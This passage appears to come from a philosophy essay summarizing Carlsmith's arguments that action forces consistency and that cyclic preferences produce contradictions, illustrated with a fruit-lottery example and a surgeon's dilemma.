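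His best argument for consistency doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. A person can't both buy the suit and not buy it, or always give everyone equal consideration while being especially helpful to her friends. He says such a policy "just isn't a thing", and someone who says she doesn't care about consistency still has to do one or the other.

Carlsmith recognises that this argument doesn't cover everything that philosophers call coherence. Someone with cyclic preferences can act on them whenever she has only two options. But he thinks cycles tend to produce plain inconsistencies elsewhere. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She must choose between two lotteries with equal chances:

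- Lottery 1 gives her apples or pears.
- Lottery 2 gives her oranges or grapes.

Lottery 1 seems better because its apples are better than Lottery 2's oranges and its pears are better than Lottery 2's grapes. But Lottery 2 also seems better, because its grapes are better than Lottery 1's apples and its oranges are better than Lottery 1's pears. If she always chooses a lottery when each of its prizes can be paired with a worse prize from the other, she must choose both, which is impossible. She could avoid this by rejecting that principle, but it is very plausible.

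Carlsmith's argument applies most directly to what people do. The surgeon can't both kill the patient and spare him, so a plan for her must choose one, and choosing the plan means deciding which value matters more in this case. The woman could make that decision and still hold both values. If she decides against the killing, she can still think that the five deaths were a terrible loss and that s is a good reason to act whenever saving the most lives doesn't require killing anyone.
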